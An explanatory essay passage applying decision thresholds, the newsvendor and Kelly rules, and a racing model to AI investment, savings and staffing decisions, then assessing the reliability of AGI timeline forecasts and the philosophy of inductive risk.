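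Leaving a degree is at the other extreme. Suppose the final year costs $50,000 in fees and lost wages, and the degree would add $300,000 to lifetime earnings in an ordinary future but nothing in a transformed one. The student should leave only if the probability of a transformed future is above 1 − 50/300, or 83%. With three years left, at a cost of $150,000, the threshold is 50%. The penalty alone for cashing in a $100,000 US retirement account early is $10,000, and the saver also loses the protection the money would have given in an ordinary old age.

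A student who wants to test a different path can ask for a year's leave of absence. If the university keeps the place open, a false alarm delays the degree by a year instead of ending it, and the student can use that year to find out how much they can achieve without a degree.

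## How much to stake when a wrong bet can be ruinous

The threshold formula shows whether to act, but many decisions about AI are also about how much to stake. A company that expects demand for computing to keep growing still has to choose between spending $20 billion on data centres and spending $200 billion. The heads of some of the biggest spenders say that investing too little would hurt their companies far more than investing too much. That is a good reason to spend something, but whether it justifies spending $200 billion depends on how likely each level of demand is and whether the company would survive being wrong.

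### The case for overspending

In July 2024, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, CEO of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether technology companies might soon have more computing capacity than they needed. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He argued that Alphabet could use any surplus elsewhere in its business, because the equipment is widely useful and lasts a long time.

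Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Meta in September 2025. Molla quotes him in *Zuckerberg* as saying that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was higher on the other side. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had committed at least $600 billion through 2028 to its US data centres and other US operations, including new staff. He was therefore prepared to lose about a third of the planned spending.

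Alphabet's capital spending, which goes mostly on servers and data centres, was $13 billion in the quarter before Pichai's remark. The table combines accounts Alphabet (2026) published in July with third-quarter figures from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
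|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $48.4 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

A European fine of $5.2 billion accounts for part of the last shortfall, but free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine. Alphabet, which had been buying back its own shares a year earlier, covered the gap by borrowing and selling new shares.

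Alphabet's spending plans also grew. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that the company expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, up from $91.4 billion in 2025. By October it forecast $195 billion to $205 billion, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* quotes the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, as expecting another significant increase in 2027.

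So far, customers are using much of what Alphabet builds. Revenue from Google Cloud, which rents out computing, rose by 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Pichai also credits AI with the fastest growth in Google searches in five years. But Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13.7% the day after the results. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record* attributes the fall to weak profits, slower advertising growth and doubts about whether the spending would pay off quickly enough.

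The good results so far show that Alphabet was right to reject the idea of an imminent glut in 2024. They are weaker evidence for future spending, because the capacity it buys will need its own customers.

### Building to a percentile

Operations researchers have a standard rule for deciding how much to build, called the newsvendor rule. A newspaper seller has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses a sale for each paper short and throws away each paper left over.

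The rule applies the threshold from the first section to one unit of capacity at a time. For each extra data centre, the relevant claim is that demand will be high enough to use it. Building it is a false alarm if it stands empty, and not building it is a miss if customers would have filled it. If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The company should keep building until the chance that the next data centre will find customers drops to 25%. At that point, there is a 75% chance that demand will be no higher than capacity. In general, the company should build up to the percentile of its demand forecast given by

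shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Suppose a company might need anything from 0 to 100 data centres, with every number equally likely. Each one it needs but lacks costs $3 billion in lost profit, and each one it builds but doesn't need costs $1 billion. Building 50, the middle of the forecast, has an expected cost of $50 billion. Building 75 reduces that to $37.5 billion. Building 100 brings it back up to $50 billion, because the company would then almost always have too many.

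Pichai's remark about reusing surplus equipment implies that a surplus is cheap. If Alphabet could recover half the cost of each unneeded data centre, the ratio in the example would rise from 3:1 to 6:1, and the company should build 86 instead of 75. But the first few spare data centres are easier to reuse than the next fifty, so the cost per spare data centre tends to rise with the size of the surplus. That is a reason to build fewer than the simple rule suggests.

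Even a very lopsided ratio only sets which percentile of the forecast to plan for. A company that was sure it would need between 40 and 60 data centres should build 55 at a ratio of 3:1, and only 58 at 9:1. "Dramatically greater" risk on one side therefore justifies doubling a budget only if the forecast also gives the larger amount a reasonable chance of being useful.

### When a surplus can end the company

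The newsvendor rule assumes that a surplus of 60 data centres is 60 times as bad as a surplus of one, which is false for a company that can't pay for 60 empty data centres.

Suppose the company in the example can lose $40 billion on unneeded data centres before it goes bankrupt. If it builds 75, it goes bankrupt whenever demand is below 35, which has a 35% chance. Bankruptcy also costs the owners all the profits the company would have made afterwards. The best number to build depends on how large those profits are.

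| Future profits lost in a bankruptcy | Best number to build | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 35% |
| $60 billion | 60 | 20% |
| $100 billion | 50 | 10% |
| $140 billion or more | 40 | 0% |

The forecast and the 3:1 ratio are the same in every row. A company that could survive 75 empty data centres should build 75, while a company with $40 billion in reserve and a valuable future should build 40. Pichai's argument may therefore be right for Alphabet and wrong for a smaller company that expects the same demand.

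A company can also go bankrupt because a claim it acted on comes true too late. Suppose an AI company with $20 billion in cash expects next year's revenue to be $100 billion, and signs contracts for $80 billion of computing. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, the company needs another $30 billion, which is more than it has in cash, so it can't pay. Revenue of $100 billion the year after wouldn't save it unless someone lent it money in the meantime. If it had signed contracts for $60 billion, it would have needed only another $10 billion and could have covered that with cash. A company whose income depends entirely on AI should therefore order less computing than one that can also draw on profits from advertising.

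Alphabet is unlikely to go bankrupt soon. It had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September 2026, and its operations had generated about $180 billion in cash over the previous year. But it has promised to spend much more than that. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, about five years of operating cash flow at that rate. In July the figure was just over $800 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The commitments extend past 2031 and include things Alphabet might want anyway, such as video rights. Alphabet has also committed $130.5 billion to data centre and energy leases that have not yet started.

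Some of Alphabet's other assets and obligations would make a slump in AI worse for the company. It has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and it may have to pay if the tenants can't, which is most likely when demand for AI is weak. Alphabet also owns shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, and Fortune reports that paper gains on those two stakes made up 69% of its record $112 billion profit in the second quarter. The Anthropic stake would probably lose much of its value in the same slump, so it shouldn't count as part of Alphabet's reserves.

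The profit figures also do not yet reflect most of the spending, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on property and equipment but deducted only $7.1 billion from its profit for depreciation. If demand disappoints, those deductions will keep growing for several years after the money is spent.

### The Kelly rule

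A person or company that will face many risky choices needs to avoid losing so much on one that it can't benefit from the next. In 1956, the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published a rule for what share of wealth to stake on each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

Take a bet that doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and loses it otherwise. Staking a share *f* multiplies total wealth by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Since the results multiply, the long-run growth rate per bet is the average of their logarithms:

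0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* is 0.2. For any even-money bet won with probability *p*, the best share to stake is 2*p* − 1, which is zero when the bettor has no advantage (*p* = 1/2).

Someone who starts with $1,000 and makes ten even-money bets, winning six and losing four, ends up with $1,223 if they stake 20% of their current money each time. If they stake 50%, they end up with $712, even though they won more often than they lost and each bet had a positive expected value. Recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain, but a win brings only 50%.

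| Share staked each time | Expected gain per bet | Median result from $1,000 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $4,500 |
| 20% | 4% | $7,490 |
| 40% | 8% | $783 |
| 50% | 10% | $33 |
| 100% | 20% | $0 |

The expected gain rises with the stake because a few lucky gamblers would win enormous sums. Someone who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth but will almost certainly end up with nothing.

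The rule is also sensitive to overconfidence. If the real chance of winning is 55%, the best stake is 10%, and someone who stakes 20% because they believe the chance is 60% will see no growth. Staking half of what the formula recommends is a common precaution. It gives up only about a quarter of the growth if the estimate was right, and in this example it is the best stake if the real chance is 55%. Nobody knows the probabilities of claims about AI to within five percentage points, so there is a strong case for staking less than the formula recommends.

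Nobody makes a hundred identical bets on AI, but the rule also works for a single bet if a given percentage rise in wealth always adds the same amount to well-being, as the retirement example in the previous section assumed. Someone who minds losses more than this assumption implies should stake less.

A better objection is that a company's owners may want it to take risks that would be reckless for a person. An investor could split their money among 100 companies, each of which bets everything on its own 60% chance of doubling. About 60 would succeed and 40 would fail, leaving the investor with a gain of around 20%. This argument works when the bets are independent. If all 100 companies bet on the claim that demand for AI will keep doubling, there is a 40% chance that the investor loses everything. The companies' staff also can't spread their risk this way, because they usually have only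 one employer.

### Savings in AI shares

Many savers have made a similar bet. Suppose someone with $200,000 believes that AI shares have a 60% chance of doubling over the next five years and a 40% chance of losing 80% of their value, while cash will hold its value. Each dollar in shares has an expected gain of 28 cents, so they would maximise their expected wealth by investing all their money and then borrowing to invest more.

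When a bet can lose only part of the stake, the Kelly share is the chance of winning divided by the fraction lost, minus the chance of losing divided by the fraction gained. For a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing 80% of it, that is 0.6/0.8 − 0.4/1, or 35% of the bankroll.

| Amount in AI shares | Wealth if they double | Wealth if they crash | Equally good certain amount |
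|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $70,000 (35%) | $270,000 | $144,000 | $210,000 |
| $180,000 (90%) | $380,000 | $56,000 | $177,000 |

The last column again assumes that equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. On that assumption, a saver who puts 90% of their savings into a bet with good odds does worse than one who doesn't bet at all. The saver's forecast about AI may still be right, even though the stake is too large.

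The right amount also depends on how the saver earns a living. With the same savings and forecast, an engineer at an AI company who would lose $60,000 of income if AI shares crashed should hold about $25,000 of the shares rather than $70,000. A translator who would lose $60,000 of income if AI succeeded should hold about $94,000 as a hedge. In practice, the engineer is more likely to own too many shares, especially if part of their pay comes in company shares.

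Borrowing to buy more shares is much more dangerous. An investor with $200,000 who borrows another $100,000 and puts everything into AI shares has shares worth $60,000 after an 80% fall and still owes $100,000. A recovery the following year wouldn't help if the lender had already forced the investor to sell.

### Racing when the race is a bad bet

So far, the cost of a miss has been the profit a company would lose. Much of that profit may go to a rival, so a mistake that is terrible for one company can matter little to everyone else. A company can also lose little from a mistake that badly harms other people.

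The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, companies race to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks, and anything they spend on speed can't go to safety. Each extra competitor makes every company spend a larger share on speed, which raises the chance of a catastrophe. Companies may keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

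A made-up example with two companies shows how this can happen. The winner gains 30, and each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, whether or not it raced. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race and 15% if only one does.

| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −8 | 10.5 |
| Company stays out | −15 | 0 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect to lose 8 each, when they could both have stayed out and lost nothing. An executive who says that the company must not miss out may be right about the company's interests, even though the race is a bad bet for the two companies together.

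In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Companies may also sincerely want regulation that binds everyone. Restricting computing power doesn't always help, because when there are few competitors, more resources can let each company spend more on safety without falling behind.

The result depends on the assumption that being first is enormously valuable. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman questions this. He doesn't think the race has a finish line. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but they can use Claude even if their friends use ChatGPT, and switching has so far been fairly easy. He also thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge about AI from spreading to competitors. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military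 espionage, where the second-best system may be useless.

If winning were worth only 10 in the example, staying out would be better whatever the rival did, and the race would end. Furman's doubt also weakens the case for overspending, because a company that can catch up later loses less by building too little now. But companies act on what they believe, and Furman notes that their spending and valuations are what you would expect from firms hoping to dominate everything.

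Mint argues the opposite, that most of the market will go to two or three firms, and concludes that the race will probably lead to overinvestment. It puts the cost of all current plans for AI infrastructure at more than $10 trillion. Suppose five companies each have a one-in-five chance of winning the entire market, and that winning without the capacity to serve it would cost a company nine times as much as building that capacity and losing. The threshold for building is then a 10% chance of winning, so all five should build enough for the whole market. Each would have followed the newsvendor rule correctly, but four fifths of the total capacity would go to waste. Customers might get cheap computing for a while.

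### Who pays for a bad bet

Borrowing can make a bad investment attractive to the people who choose it. Suppose a company puts $20 billion of its own money and $80 billion of borrowed money into data centres. The data centres are equally likely to end up worth $150 billion or $30 billion, so their average value is $90 billion, $10 billion less than they cost.

If the investments turn out well, the owners repay the loan and keep $70 billion. If not, the company goes bankrupt and the owners get nothing. At even odds and ignoring interest, the owners receive an average of $35 billion for the $20 billion they put in. The lenders get back either the full $80 billion they lent or only $30 billion, an average of $55 billion. The owners' average gain of $15 billion is possible only because the lenders lose an average of $25 billion.

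Lenders who understood this would charge more. To break even, they would have to collect $130 billion if the project succeeded. The owners would then get an average of $10 billion and would have no reason to build. Bad projects of this kind therefore go ahead when lenders are too optimistic or when somebody else guarantees the debt. A guarantee like Alphabet's protects the lender by moving the loss to Alphabet's shareholders.

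Pension funds commonly own both shares and bonds, so they can gain as shareholders or lose as bondholders. A fund that owned all of the company's shares and bonds in the example would, on average, gain $15 billion on the shares and lose $25 billion on the bonds. That is a net loss of $10 billion for its members, most of whom would never have heard of the project.

Furman expects a bear market and real problems in the credit system if AI fails to raise productivity, or if it raises productivity but competition prevents companies from profiting. He doesn't expect anything like the global financial crisis, because the parts of the financial system that hold these risks are better able to absorb losses. Companies can therefore lose a fairly large amount without harming many other people, but that amount isn't unlimited, and he puts the total bet in the trillions.

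### Cutting staff in advance

An employer that dismisses people because it expects AI to do their work is also making a bet, and can stake too much. Suppose a company employs 100 people to answer customers' questions. Its managers think that with AI it will need between 40 and 100 of them next year, and they consider every number in that range equally likely. Keeping one person too many costs $50,000. Being one person short costs $150,000 in lost customers, recruitment and training.

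Since a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the company should again plan for the 75th percentile and keep 85 people, at an expected cost of about $1.1 million. Keeping 70, the middle of the forecast, would cost $1.5 million. If the managers believed the most optimistic claim about the software and kept only 40, the expected cost would be $4.5 million.

If about 15 people leave each year, the company can get down to 85 without dismissing anyone. It can then see how many questions the software handles before deciding whether to replace the next person who leaves. Dismissing people and hiring them back later is a poor substitute, because the best of them may have found other jobs and the company will have lost what they knew about its customers. The calculation also leaves out what dismissed workers lose, which would be another reason to go slowly if the company had to pay for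 it.

A company that cuts jobs now on the basis of economy-wide productivity gains from AI is acting on a forecast, since Furman sees no large effect of AI on productivity so far. Alphabet, one of the companies that have staked the most on AI, had 198,933 employees in June 2026, 6% more than a year earlier, though some may have joined through acquisitions and the total could hide cuts in particular departments.

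## How far forecasts about AI can be relied on

Using a threshold requires a probability to compare it with, and forecasters disagree widely about AI. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold lies between their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a claim a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. If the threshold for acting is 30%, only the second forecast justifies acting, but at 2% both do, and at 80% neither does. The translator's evening course was worth taking if the claim's probability was above about 6%. Both forecasts exceed that, so the translator could enrol without deciding which forecaster to trust.

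At a threshold of 30%, a false alarm costs 30 for every 70 that a miss costs. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 10% and another gives 60%. Someone who trusts them equally should use 35% and act, at an expected cost of 19.5. If they could find out whose probability was right, they would act only if it was 60%, and the expected cost would average 9.5. Settling the disagreement is therefore worth 10. It would be worth nothing at a threshold of 2% or 80%, because both forecasts would lead to the same decision.

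### Forecasts of different events

Much of the argument is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The term loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but forecasters use different precise definitions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AGI will arrive. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting world events. In the survey question, AGI arrives when most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

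People on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, predict when a single AI system will, among other things, pass a long conversational test and assemble a model car. Over 2025 and 2026, the median predicted date moved later.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will reach two milestones. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

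| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
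| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying their probabilities for each date by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since multiplying the median answers to two questions need not give the exact median for the combined question.

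The question is also about what the panel will think, and the panel's views may lag behind the technology. Answers to such questions are hard to report well. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it presented one of them.

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and of AGI in 2050 could both be right, because AI research is only one of the occupations that AGI covers. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. He thinks the system might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the occupation.

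But the forecasts about white-collar work differ in substance as well as wording. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI can automate all of it before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of something similar by 2039. The panel's extra conditions, that the system be on sale and affordable, might explain a few years of the difference but hardly all of it.

Some forecasts are too vague to check against what happens. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 edition with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich gave no definition, so nobody will know how to grade it. Benaich does grade his predictions, and he scored the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

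### A forecast that moved twice in a year

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. The group's August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. At that point, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI sooner than his colleagues do, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. By November, he and all his co-authors thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027.

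Other people changed their minds in the same order. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he recorded a video about why experts had come to expect AGI later, but opinion had begun to swing back before he could publish it.

The main reason for the November change was METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

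Other close observers had also expected less. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR collected that figure through informal polls and interviews.

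Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in several ways. Extending recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Fitting an exponential curve to employees' reported productivity gives mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on measurements from a single company, so the agreement between the dates is less reassuring than it looks. The February date also comes from runs that, in August, the group considered very unlikely, and it hasn't yet worked out why the model was wrong.

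Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. Using figures released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, Naam finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than on the benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements implies. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures. His evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies, so both could be accurate.

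Other forecasters also moved their forecasts earlier or arrived at ones close to the new forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and wants plans that would still work if it came later. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

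Anyone who had planned around the AI Futures Project's median date would have had to revise their plans twice in a year. Planning for a wide range of dates, as Ord recommends, would have required less revision.

### Too slow on some questions, too fast on others

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

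In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks his own and other people's forecasts against what happened. His estimates for FrontierMath (hard maths problems) and LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
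| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (expert median) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in 2024) | Apparently September 2026, not yet confirmed |

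The five mistakes share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend continued, the forecasts that depended on it were all wrong in the same direction. The table is therefore good evidence that forecasters misjudged one trend, but weaker evidence that they will misjudge the next.

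Todd finds that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly so. Someone who expected anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

*AI 2027* has been wrong in both directions, first appearing far too fast and then, within a short time, too slow. According to the *AI 2027* team's earlier assessment, cited on the blog Second Thoughts, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, but AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as predicted. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the prediction and has since passed it. Todd writes that the scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. And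 if Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's estimate correctly, the research speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario.

The forecasts that were too low were mostly about tests and revenue. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too high because it depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators would respond. Naam's figures suggest that progress on real work lags behind progress on benchmarks inside AI companies too. The translator, whose decision depends on pay, shouldn't raise a forecast of falling rates just because AI surprised mathematicians.

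### What a passed date shows

A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see about half of these dates pass before the event happened.

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 10%, and a listener trusts them equally. If 2027 ends without AGI, an outcome the first forecaster gave a 50% chance and the second 90%, the listener's trust in the first should fall only from 50% to 36%. If AGI does arrive by then, trust in the first should rise to 83%.

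When something happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely, it is much stronger evidence against the forecast than a median date passing without the predicted event. The experts had given AI nearly four times the probability of winning olympiad gold that the superforecasters had, so its win favoured the experts by that factor. By the same reasoning, the November speed-up counts heavily against the AI Futures Project's August model, even though it moved the group back towards its original, earlier dates.

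Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal prediction, the year he thought most likely. His median had already moved to 2028, and the other authors had later medians. The post suggests treating *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly. If events move more slowly, a reader who had given equal weight to this estimate and a sceptic's estimate of 2% should still give the first 45% of the weight.

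A critic can fairly complain that this makes long-range forecasts almost impossible to refute. The best remedy is for forecasters to answer many questions for which their median dates are early. If the forecasts are well judged, each event has an even chance of happening by its median date, so ten unrelated events would all fail to happen by then only about once in a thousand times. But questions about AI are usually related, so ten of them may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

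Ord's interview covers 14 common mistakes with AI timelines. One is keeping the central date but dropping the error bars. Another is treating a forecast of what AI could do as a forecast of what it will do. A third is extending a trend with no known endpoint. Even if the length of task that AI can complete keeps growing at the rate METR has measured, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. People have also repeatedly assumed that the current benchmark was the last one AI needed to master, then found that AI mastered it and still lacked some other ability.

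Ord thinks recent progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. He also doubts that AI research consists mainly of small improvements that current models could find on their own. METR published evidence on that point four months after his July interview, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders still can't tell how much of his doubt is justified.

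He warns just as strongly against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In his volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case of an early eruption and earthworks in case of a late one.

### Whether the costs of error belong in the forecast

The threshold rule keeps the probability separate from the costs. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep the two separate.

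In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that weighing the consequences of error is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

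Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and the scientist can't know how much harm an error would do in each. A forecast of AI-run cyberattacks might reach a hospital with a threshold of 4% and a shop with a threshold of 40%. If the probability is 15%, only the hospital should act, so no single verdict would be right for both.

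Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who puts the probability at 15% has accepted another hypothesis, namely that 15% is the right number. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about that degree. Rudner's point is still a useful warning that a stated probability is uncertain.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make well before they reach a probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Anyone classifying an unclear slide risks seeing a tumour that isn't there or missing a real one, and Douglas argues that the consequences of each error should influence the classification. The final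 probability depends on these judgements, even if the scientist simply reports it, as Jeffrey wanted.

Heather Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) distinguishes two roles for values in science. They may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not take the place of evidence. Because an error could kill people, a safety researcher may ask for stronger proof that a model is harmless, but may not treat the possible deaths as evidence that the model is harmful.

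AI forecasters face choices like those of the pathologists. METR's estimate of 1.9 includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who counted only public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. An analyst more worried about missing an acceleration than about raising a false alarm might include the unreleased models, and one with the opposite priority might leave them out.

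Douglas is right that every probability involves such choices. But the analyst can often publish both results to show readers how much the choice matters, which comes closer to Jeffrey's ideal than picking one without telling them. When there are too many choices to report separately, the analyst can at least say which error they tried harder to avoid.

### Counting the costs twice

Some forecasters change their final number, perhaps raising it to prompt action or lowering it to avoid ridicule. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver describes how the Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, exaggerated small chances of rain. When it forecast a 20% chance, rain fell only about 5% of the time. Viewers blamed the forecaster when they got wet without warning but hardly noticed when they carried an umbrella needlessly.

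A viewer who takes an umbrella at a 10% chance of rain is already accounting for how much worse it is to get wet than to carry one. The broadcaster accounts for this a second time by exaggerating the chance of rain.

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for acting is 10%. A forecaster believes the chance of a harmful AI incident is 5%, but multiplies the odds by nine because missing it would be so bad. The odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, and the published forecast becomes 32%. An official who compares 32% with 10% will act. Given the forecaster's actual estimate of 5%, the official would have held back, which is the better choice because, if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.95 from acting and 0.45 from holding back.

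Someone who acts on the exaggerated forecast is in effect using a different threshold for the honest one. If *a* is the cost of a false alarm and *b* the cost of a miss, multiplying the odds by *b*/*a* changes the threshold from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to

*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Correct threshold | Threshold if costs count twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
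| 1:3 | 25% | 10% |
| 1:9 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1:99 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 9:1 | 90% | 98.8% |

The distortion is worst where the costs of error are most unequal, as in arguments about catastrophe. It also works in the other direction, when a forecaster lowers the probability because a false alarm would be very costly and so makes decision-makers wait for near certainty.

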